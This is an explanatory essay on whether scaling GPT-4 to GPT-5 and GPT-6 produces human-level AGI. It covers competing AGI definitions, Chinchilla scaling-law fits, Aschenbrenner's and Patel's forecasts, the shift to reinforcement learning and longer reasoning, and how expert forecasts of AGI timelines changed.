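# Would scaling GPT-4 to GPT-5 or GPT-6 produce human-level AGI, and what would that do to society's progress?

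## What do "GPT-5", "GPT-6" and "human-level AGI" mean in this question?

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Over the following months, many people forecast that one or two more generations of such models would perform about as well as top human specialists at most tasks. They usually called the expected models GPT-5 and GPT-6, and the expected level of ability artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some thought an explosion would follow, with AI systems building better AI systems faster and faster. Others accepted the forecast about ability but thought the new systems would be like many more capable workers, speeding up society's progress without causing an explosion. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), so the forecast about ability can now be checked against real products. That requires knowing what the forecasters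 meant by a generation, and which of several incompatible standards they meant by AGI.

### Models, compute and generations

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce an answer, an essay or a piece of software. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model text whose next word is already known, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. Developers call the long first stage, on a huge body of text, pretraining. In post-training, they use examples of good answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions to make the model useful.

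Companies usually sell a model inside a harness, which is software that gives it tasks, carries out its actions and manages its memory. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the model and harness together. They concede that, awkwardly, the same model then counts as more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

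Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. The public figures for GPT-4 come from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that put the training run at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

At the time of the forecasts, a new GPT generation meant a large jump in training compute. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes a speaker from OpenAI on the "convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". On this convention, the forecasts' GPT-5 would have about 100 times GPT-4's training compute, and GPT-6 about 10,000 times. GPT-4.5 fits as a half step, since two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, and Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying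 that it had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Transformer estimates that a full step, 100 times GPT-4's pretraining, would occupy about 800,000 of the newer H100 chips for months.

OpenAI's product names don't indicate a fixed increase in scale. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, was the last model that OpenAI built by the old method of increasing model size and data, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. This estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks that the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. Even so, the GPT-5 that people can buy is not the GPT-5 of the 2023 forecasts. "GPT-6" now refers to more than one model, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work*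 (2026) lists a November 2026 test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Information Age reports that OpenAI called the original Astra "a generational leap in capability", but OpenAI was judging its own model, and by ability rather than scale.

Effective compute best preserves the older meaning. It is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so an algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the computation triples effective compute. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for chips that do more per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and warn that each factor is uncertain. At that rate, a generation in the older sense, a hundredfold increase, takes about two years.

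### Four definitions of AGI

The term AGI has never had one agreed meaning. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system must work with little supervision and do better than people, not just as well, at most of the work people are paid for. The comparison is presumably with the people who now do each job, such as patent lawyers for drafting patents, rather than with the average adult, which makes the bar high. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The threshold could therefore move even if the machine stayed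 the same. OpenAI has also used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", to which Johnson replied, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

Legg sets a lower starting point in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind interview from December 2025. His scale begins with "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the entire range of human cognition, including creating a new scientific theory or a symphony, and superintelligence lies beyond it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his proposed test. The system must first pass all the typical tasks, which requires great breadth but only modest skill. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with full access to every detail of the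 system. If they find none, the system counts as minimal AGI.

Legg has written that AGI means beating typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to this definition in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, calling it a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts he and Legg had publicly set a year earlier. But Legg also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he meant a machine able to do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, "possibly more". His own usage therefore seems fairly consistent, though it may differ from what he and Marcus had agreed on.

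Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper on "levels of AGI" with Legg among its authors, give up on a single threshold. They grade a system against adults who have the relevant skill, so that only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English:

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
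| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The tasks include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high, though below 100 percent. They judge a system by what it can do in tests, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because law or custom can keep a capable system from being used. On this scale, they write, Legg's original definition of AGI matches "Competent AGI" and OpenAI's Charter matches "Exceptional AGI", so two of the best-known definitions are two levels apart.

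*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its standard comes from the tests that psychologists give to people. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, speed and the storage of long-term memories, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on test scores. Each ability contributes 10 percent of the total score, and only a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues caution against reading the total alone, since a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also say that the score does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

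The choice of definition alone can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against several kinds of definition. The claim passed on definitions based on task performance. It failed on those based on psychological test batteries, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and on those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged on economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. Even so, more test results will not settle an argument between people who are measuring different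 things, and the argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI is partly of this kind.

### Average person, top specialist, all the experts together

The term "human-level" doesn't specify which humans to compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system that scores above the median on all ten of their cognitive faculties (a list that differs somewhat from that of Hendrycks and colleagues) has matched at least half the sample on each. They treat reaching the 99th percentile on all ten as a separate and much stronger result.

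Even the 99th percentile of all adults is below the level of the best specialists. In contract law, the tenth-best of a thousand randomly chosen adults may well not be a lawyer. Morris and colleagues rank a system among people who have the skill, so their 99th percentile is a lawyer whom other lawyers consult. Two studies could therefore both report "99th percentile" for systems with very different abilities.

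Top-human performance means matching the best specialists in a field, and the forecasts made after GPT-4 were about this level. A system that reached it in most fields would be unlike any person, because nobody is a leading cardiologist, tax lawyer and mathematician at once. Genewein and colleagues, who use "AGI" only for performance at the level of the median human, say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

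Their own bar for superintelligence is much higher. It would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010, so that the humans cannot win by first building a superintelligence. The gap between this and a top specialist matters a great deal for society. A machine as good as a leading chemist gives the world another leading chemist, or as many as the available chips can run, whereas a superintelligence would outdo the whole field of chemistry. The forecasts about GPT-5 and GPT-6 did not require a superintelligence.

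People use "AGI" for different levels of ability. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) labels average-human ability "weak" AGI, expert ability at most tasks "partial" AGI, and ability at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks "full" AGI.

A model that meets a demanding definition of AGI could still fail a less demanding one. It could do a top specialist's work at most tasks and still fail Legg's test for minimal AGI because his testers found an ordinary task it does badly. A model could also pass Legg's test while being mediocre at everything. The "Exceptional" level and the Charter's definition are the closest matches to the forecast in this question.

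### What the models can do, and what follows

The capability claim is that successive generations of language models will reach roughly top-human performance at most tasks. Testing models can support or refute it. Predicting economic growth or the pace of science from it requires further assumptions, such as how many copies of a model the available chips can run and how much of research consists of thinking.

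People who accept the capability claim disagree about what such models would do. On the acceleration view, the models would speed up their own improvement and cause an intelligence explosion. On the added-workforce view, they would act like a large addition of capable people. People who reject the capability claim can also disagree about whether an explosion would happen.

| | Expects an explosion | Expects no explosion |
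|---|---|---|
| Accepts the capability claim | Acceleration view: models as good as top researchers build better models, ever faster | Added-workforce view: progress quickens, as it would with many more capable people |
| Rejects the capability claim | Models stay below top people at most tasks but become good enough at AI research to start the loop | Models stay below top people at most tasks and spread as earlier useful technologies did |

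Somebody in the lower left cell doubts that one or two more generations would match top people at most tasks, but expects an automated research effort to close the gap afterwards. This position is coherent, though it looks odd. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies that would automate it know its workflows better than anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise list "Recursive AI", a system that conducts all of AI research and development without human input, as something that could arrive before or after AGI.

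### Two kinds of explosion

"Explosion" also has two senses. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. They describe progress over the last few years as fast but steady, which does not meet this definition.

Explosive economic growth usually means world output growing by about 30 percent a year or more, compared with about 3 percent today. At 3 percent the world economy doubles in roughly 23 years, and at 30 percent in under three. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* predicts "double-digit GDP growth", which is also a claim about output and may be milder than it sounds. Growth of 10 percent a year would be extraordinary for a rich country, doubling output in about seven years, but it is still a third of the explosive rate.

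An intelligence explosion could happen while the economy grows at about its old pace. Chan and colleagues take the prospect of such an explosion very seriously, but they grant that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have to give approval.

The economy could also change radically without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe a "Cognitive Industrialization" in which the best models stop improving and only get cheaper to run. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold every year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a few laboratories can afford now. Genewein and colleagues do not claim that this would raise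 growth to 30 percent a year, and they note that tasks that still need people could become the bottleneck.

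## Why did people expect GPT-5 or GPT-6 to reach human level?

The forecasts made after GPT-4 relied on a pattern researchers had measured for years. Models trained with more compute predict text better, and researchers can calculate the improvement in advance with a short formula. Forecasters disagreed about the further steps needed to get from better prediction to the work of a top specialist.

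### Scaling laws

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss falls along a power law as the model, the training text and the compute grow. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold increase in scale. Under a power law, each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same fraction, so the gains continue but keep shrinking.

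Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that anyone with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion. The earlier team had used the same training schedule for every run and measured some losses before the schedule finished, which made training on less text look worse than it is. To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. It used the same compute as an older model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

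Their formula for the loss is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so any compute budget has a best split between model size and training data, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

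The constants come from fitting the formula to the results of training runs, and the first fit was flawed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading each point's position and colour in the image file. The original constants fitted these points badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The original team later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early.

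The table shows both sets of constants and the loss each predicts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about GPT-4's compute, and at 100 times that.

| | Original fit | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Loss at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.76 | 1.85 |

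With the re-estimated constants, the best use of GPT-4's compute budget is a model with about 445 billion parameters trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. The size penalty is 0.043 and the training penalty is 0.041, for a loss of 1.90. With 100 times the compute, the best model has about 4.7 trillion parameters and 71 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to 0.019 and 0.018, and the loss falls to 1.85. Increasing compute by another factor of 100, which would make a GPT-6 by OpenAI's old convention, lowers the loss to 1.83.

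These numbers are rough. In the experiments where Hoffmann and colleagues held compute fixed, the largest budget was several thousand times smaller than GPT-4's. The two fits also disagree widely at GPT-4's compute. The original constants predict a loss of 1.82 there, but with the re-estimated constants, a model would need millions of times as much compute to reach that loss. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can significantly change a study's conclusions.

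### From loss to abilities

The re-estimate implies that a full GPT generation lowers the loss by about 2.5 percent. That reduction is more than half of the loss that training can remove, which sounds much more impressive. You can't infer from either figure whether the larger model can draft a sound contract.

The loss is an average over every token in a huge body of text, and only a few of those tokens decide whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time finishes the task about 5 percent of the time, which makes it useless for the task. At 99.5 percent per step, it finishes 61 percent of the time and is fairly good. If such steps made up one token in a hundred, this improvement would lower the average loss by about 0.0003, less than a hundredth of the fall from 1.90 to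 1.85. The loss can also fall for trivial reasons, such as the model memorising more football results.

The loss also doesn't measure how models compare with people at work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) is a debate between an invented believer in scaling and an invented sceptic. The sceptic points out that models already beat humans at predicting the next token. Yet GPT-4 was plainly worse than people at most jobs. Forecasters therefore need some other way to get from compute to human-level work.

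### Aschenbrenner's count

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He counted the orders of magnitude by which effective compute had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4, estimated that it would grow by about as much again by the end of 2027, and asked what that second jump would bring.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
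|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

He assumed that compute and algorithms would each improve by about half an order of magnitude a year. Over four years, those rates give a combined factor of 10,000, a tenth of his best guess of 100,000. The remaining factor of ten must come either from the larger of the two computing clusters he considered or from the extra time, since the end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release. By OpenAI's old convention, his best guess is a little beyond GPT-6.

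He then added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model may fail a hard maths problem if it has to answer immediately, but solve it if it can work step by step. Human ratings in post-training, access to tools and a longer working memory also remove such limits. He cited tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the raw GPT-4 completed 5 percent of a set of multi-step tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20 percent, and later improvements to the training and surrounding software raised this to nearly 40 percent.

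He expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could make good use of hundreds of tokens on a problem, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be like months of work. An earlier study of the board game Hex had found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. He reasoned that if the same ratio held for language models, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be equivalent to about three of training. That assumption is very uncertain because Hex, unlike many language tasks, has fixed rules and a clear winner.

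Aschenbrenner turned this into a forecast by comparing the models to schoolchildren. GPT-2 was like a preschooler who could string together a few plausible sentences, GPT-3 was like an elementary school student, and GPT-4 was like a smart high-schooler who does better than most classmates on exams. He argued that if one jump led from preschool to the top of high school, another of the same size should lead to models that outperform people with PhDs and the best experts in a field. Once unhobbled, such a model could work like a remote employee and do practically any job a person can do from a computer. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", defining AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

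The argument depends almost entirely on the step from compute to school ages. Other people can check and correct the estimated orders of magnitude, but the school ages summarise what impressed people about each model, and Aschenbrenner called the comparison highly imperfect. GPT-4 could answer far more legal questions than any high-schooler, but it could not have done a summer job at a law firm. Even if we accept all three ages, the data don't show that the gap between high school and the top of a profession equals the gap between preschool and high school, and most people who finish high school never become leading specialists, however long they study.

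He answered that abilities, too, improve smoothly with scale when researchers score them the right way. OpenAI had reported a steady trend in GPT-4's coding performance over six orders of magnitude of compute, using the average logarithm of the success rate. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks abilities appear at random. In the example of the 100 steps, the jump from 5 to 61 percent would also look gradual on a logarithmic scale if we had measured models in between. He could also point to doubters' poor predictions. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models went from about 5 percent to 50 percent in roughly a year, although surveyed researchers had expected minimal progress over several years.

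But a trend in test scores only predicts later scores on the same test. Someone still has to decide which score means a model can do a specialist's job, and Aschenbrenner decided by analogy. I think his argument shows that a large improvement is very likely, but not how far up the human range it would go. He himself said that the error bars were large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of text.

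### The data shortage

In the worked example, developers would soon run short of training text. A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would ideally train on 71 trillion tokens, and for a GPT-6 in the old sense the ideal would be about 670 trillion. By Aschenbrenner's figures, Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contains about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Developers can repeat text, but he cited research in which repetition had almost no benefit after 16 rounds, and 16 times 30 trillion is only 480 trillion.

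Patel's sceptic uses a larger compute target, 10³⁵ FLOP, which he gets by extending the scaling curves to an AI that can write a scientific paper. That is five billion times GPT-4's compute, and 500,000 times that of a GPT-6 scaled up 10,000-fold from GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10³⁵ FLOP would need nearly 600 quadrillion tokens. The sceptic says this is 100,000 times more data than exists, and warns that people hear "five orders of magnitude" as if it meant five times.

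The estimate deserves less trust than its exactness suggests, and the sceptic himself calls such curves "handwavy". It is an estimate of the compute a model needs before its paper-length text is indistinguishable from what a person might have written, but a system could do useful research and still write in a recognisably artificial way. The figure also assumes 2023 algorithms. Google DeepMind's researchers, quoted earlier, say effective compute is growing tenfold a year. At that rate, an increase by a factor of five billion would take a little under ten years from GPT-4's release, which would put the paper-writing AI in the early 2030s, provided that the better algorithms also learn more from each token.

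Patel's believer replies instead that most web text is junk for training, so it is remarkable that training on it produced GPT-4 at all. He says models could make better data themselves. Once a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, developers can reward the successful attempts, and the success rate climbs to 10% and then 90%. Even an imperfect model can help grade the attempts, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

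The sceptic answered that nobody had shown that this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, could give a model new abilities. In December 2023 that was a fair objection. He also complained that popular tests rewarded memory, with questions such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, GPT-4 solved 1.7 percent of the problems.

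Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the sceptic was right. His view depended on synthetic data and self-play working, because he saw no other way around the shortage of training data. They did not fail, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better agent software have all kept delivering gains so far. This removes the sceptic's strongest argument for an early stop, though a method that works well on problems with checkable answers may help less with work that nobody can check.

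### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text how ordinary objects behave, because nobody writes such things down. For example, he said, everyone knows that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Aschenbrenner replied that a year later GPT-4 could easily reason about such situations.

The reply refutes LeCun's prediction, but it is weaker evidence against the broader idea that a system needs a working model of the physical world to act in it competently. A system could answer questions about a table without being able to clear one. This idea matters less to the forecast about GPT-5 and GPT-6 than it may seem, because lawyers and programmers do most of their work in words and on screens.

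Gary Marcus had spent years publishing lists of language models' mistakes and treating them as signs of a deeper limit. Aschenbrenner replied that GPT-3 solved the problems Marcus had listed for GPT-2, and GPT-4 solved those he had listed for GPT-3. That record makes the lists weak evidence of a deeper limit. Marcus can still say that there is a new list for each model, which is a serious objection for forecasters who require AGI to have no such gaps. But the forecast that models would match top people at *most* tasks could be right even if they still failed at many others.

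More recently, Marcus (2026) writes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that AGI will not arrive this decade, a position that rests on a high standard for AGI. He adopts the definition that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, gave in January 2026: a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those of Einstein, Mozart and Picasso. Hassabis added physical skill at the level of elite athletes. A machine could fall far short of that standard and still do most office work as well as the best office workers.

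Marcus has also been too confident about what models would not do. According to Todd, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Formal validation could take years, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

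### How the forecasts moved

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd, a member who was more optimistic than most of the others, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best system scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, did worse than AI experts. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

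*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, was more accurate than most forecasts. It follows an imagined company whose systems automate first coding and then AI research. Todd writes that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held from its publication in April 2025, events it places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks were right to expect no large effect yet on GDP or employment, so rapid gains in test scores do not automatically lead to rapid change in the wider economy.

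Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to compare because each uses its own definition. In the table, Hassabis's estimates come from Marcus and from *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). Shane Legg's come from The Decoder and the business magazine Inc. Russia. The panel's estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

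| Forecaster | What counts as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, December 2023 | Automates most cognitive labour | 70 percent by 2040 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Does the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 |
| Legg, December 2025 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50 percent by 2028 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Everything human minds can do, plus physical skill | 5 to 10 years |
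| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Hassabis, autumn 2026 | Probably close to his January definition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Probably minimal AGI | 65 percent before 2028 |

Much of the gap between Legg's forecast and the LEAP experts' comes from their different definitions of AGI. Legg's minimal AGI requires ordinary competence at ordinary tasks, and in December 2025 he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The LEAP definition requires near-top performance in every such occupation, so a single occupation where AI lags could delay it for decades. The forecasts about GPT-5 and GPT-6 use a standard between these two, requiring performance at least as high as LEAP's but only on most tasks.

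Definitions explain less of the change in Hassabis's estimate, which fell from 5–10 years to 2–3 within 2026. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a September essay by Hassabis, Legg and a colleague that still defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That wording omits the physical skill, which would make the target somewhat easier. Hassabis attributed part of his new confidence to progress with AI agents. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so I would not treat his date as a pure estimate.

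Legg's 65 percent comes second-hand from Inc. Russia, which reports the rise from 50 percent without quoting him and writes only "AGI". The new figure presumably refers to minimal AGI, as the 50 percent did. Two months earlier, he had told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved. He was therefore giving roughly two-to-one odds that the remaining gaps, which included some basic tasks, would close in little more than a year.

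## Was it scaling that took GPT-4 to GPT-6?

Scaling explains part of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have built the models that forecasters had in mind in 2023, with 100 and then 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. It took half a step in that direction with GPT-4.5, switched to other methods for GPT-5, and returned to much larger training runs with GPT-6 Astra.

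### GPT-4.5 and the price of more pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks the project was probably an attempt at GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. According to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, pretraining GPT-4.5 took about ten times GPT-4's compute. He found everything a little better, though in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times its price for the older GPT-4o. Such a small improvement at that price encouraged claims that scaling had stalled.

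With the re-estimated constants, the scaling formula predicts that a tenfold increase over GPT-4's compute lowers the loss from 1.90 to 1.87, so anyone who trusted it should have expected a modest gain. Another tenfold increase would cost about ten times as much again and lower the loss by only two-thirds as much. GPT-4.5 is therefore weak evidence that the scaling laws broke, and better evidence that following them had become an expensive way to improve a product.

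### Rewarding right answers and thinking for longer

By then, developers had found something cheaper to scale: reinforcement learning, the method of rewarding successful attempts that Patel's believer had counted on.

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training program raises the probability of every token in the two right attempts, in proportion to the 0.75 by which their reward exceeds the average, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong attempts, in proportion to the 0.25 by which theirs falls short. Over many thousands of problems, useful habits such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working become more common, even if nobody wrote examples of them.

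This method needs a reliable checker. A program can compare a number with the known answer or run tests on software, but no program can reliably tell whether a legal brief will persuade a judge. The model also has to succeed sometimes. If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more useful because the model starts out able to solve more problems at least occasionally.

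Developers can also use more compute when the model answers a question. One way is to have the model write out its working. It does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more calculation per problem and lets it build on earlier steps. Another way is to run several attempts at once. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts, though something still has to pick the correct one. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) describes Astra as working somewhat like this, with a lead agent that proposes a hypothesis and other agents that test alternatives and check results in parallel.

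A developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking every time somebody asks a question. Longer thinking also works well with reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, was the first widely used "reasoning model" built this way.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute

Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI illustrates the change with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI says the tenfold reduction in pretraining is a rough estimate, based on limited data, and that it varies with the benchmark.

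OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments, which are slower and more expensive on large models. Good training problems also take time to design, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI probably pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, and released that as GPT-5 in August 2025.

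The saving was temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that costs $2 million would cost $200 million eight months later, and scaling it further would cost as much as scaling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Had progress stalled?

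Many people saw GPT-5 as proof that progress had stalled. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his account, bigger pretraining runs produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, but then the returns diminished. Companies turned to post-training, which could improve their products but not produce more large leaps. He asked whether AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while".

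Newport was right that the methods had changed and that GPT-5 was a small step from the models just before it. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, by the blogger Zvi (2025), agreed that GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement on o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, but called it a very large improvement on the original GPT-4, in line with the trend. Only GPT-3.5 had come between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users got the improvement in stages and hardly noticed how large it was in total.

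The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, offers a way to measure that total. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. It assumes that results follow an S-shaped curve:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50 percent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius, so a model with a score of 165 is not 10 percent more capable than one with 150. The scale also has no mark for human level.

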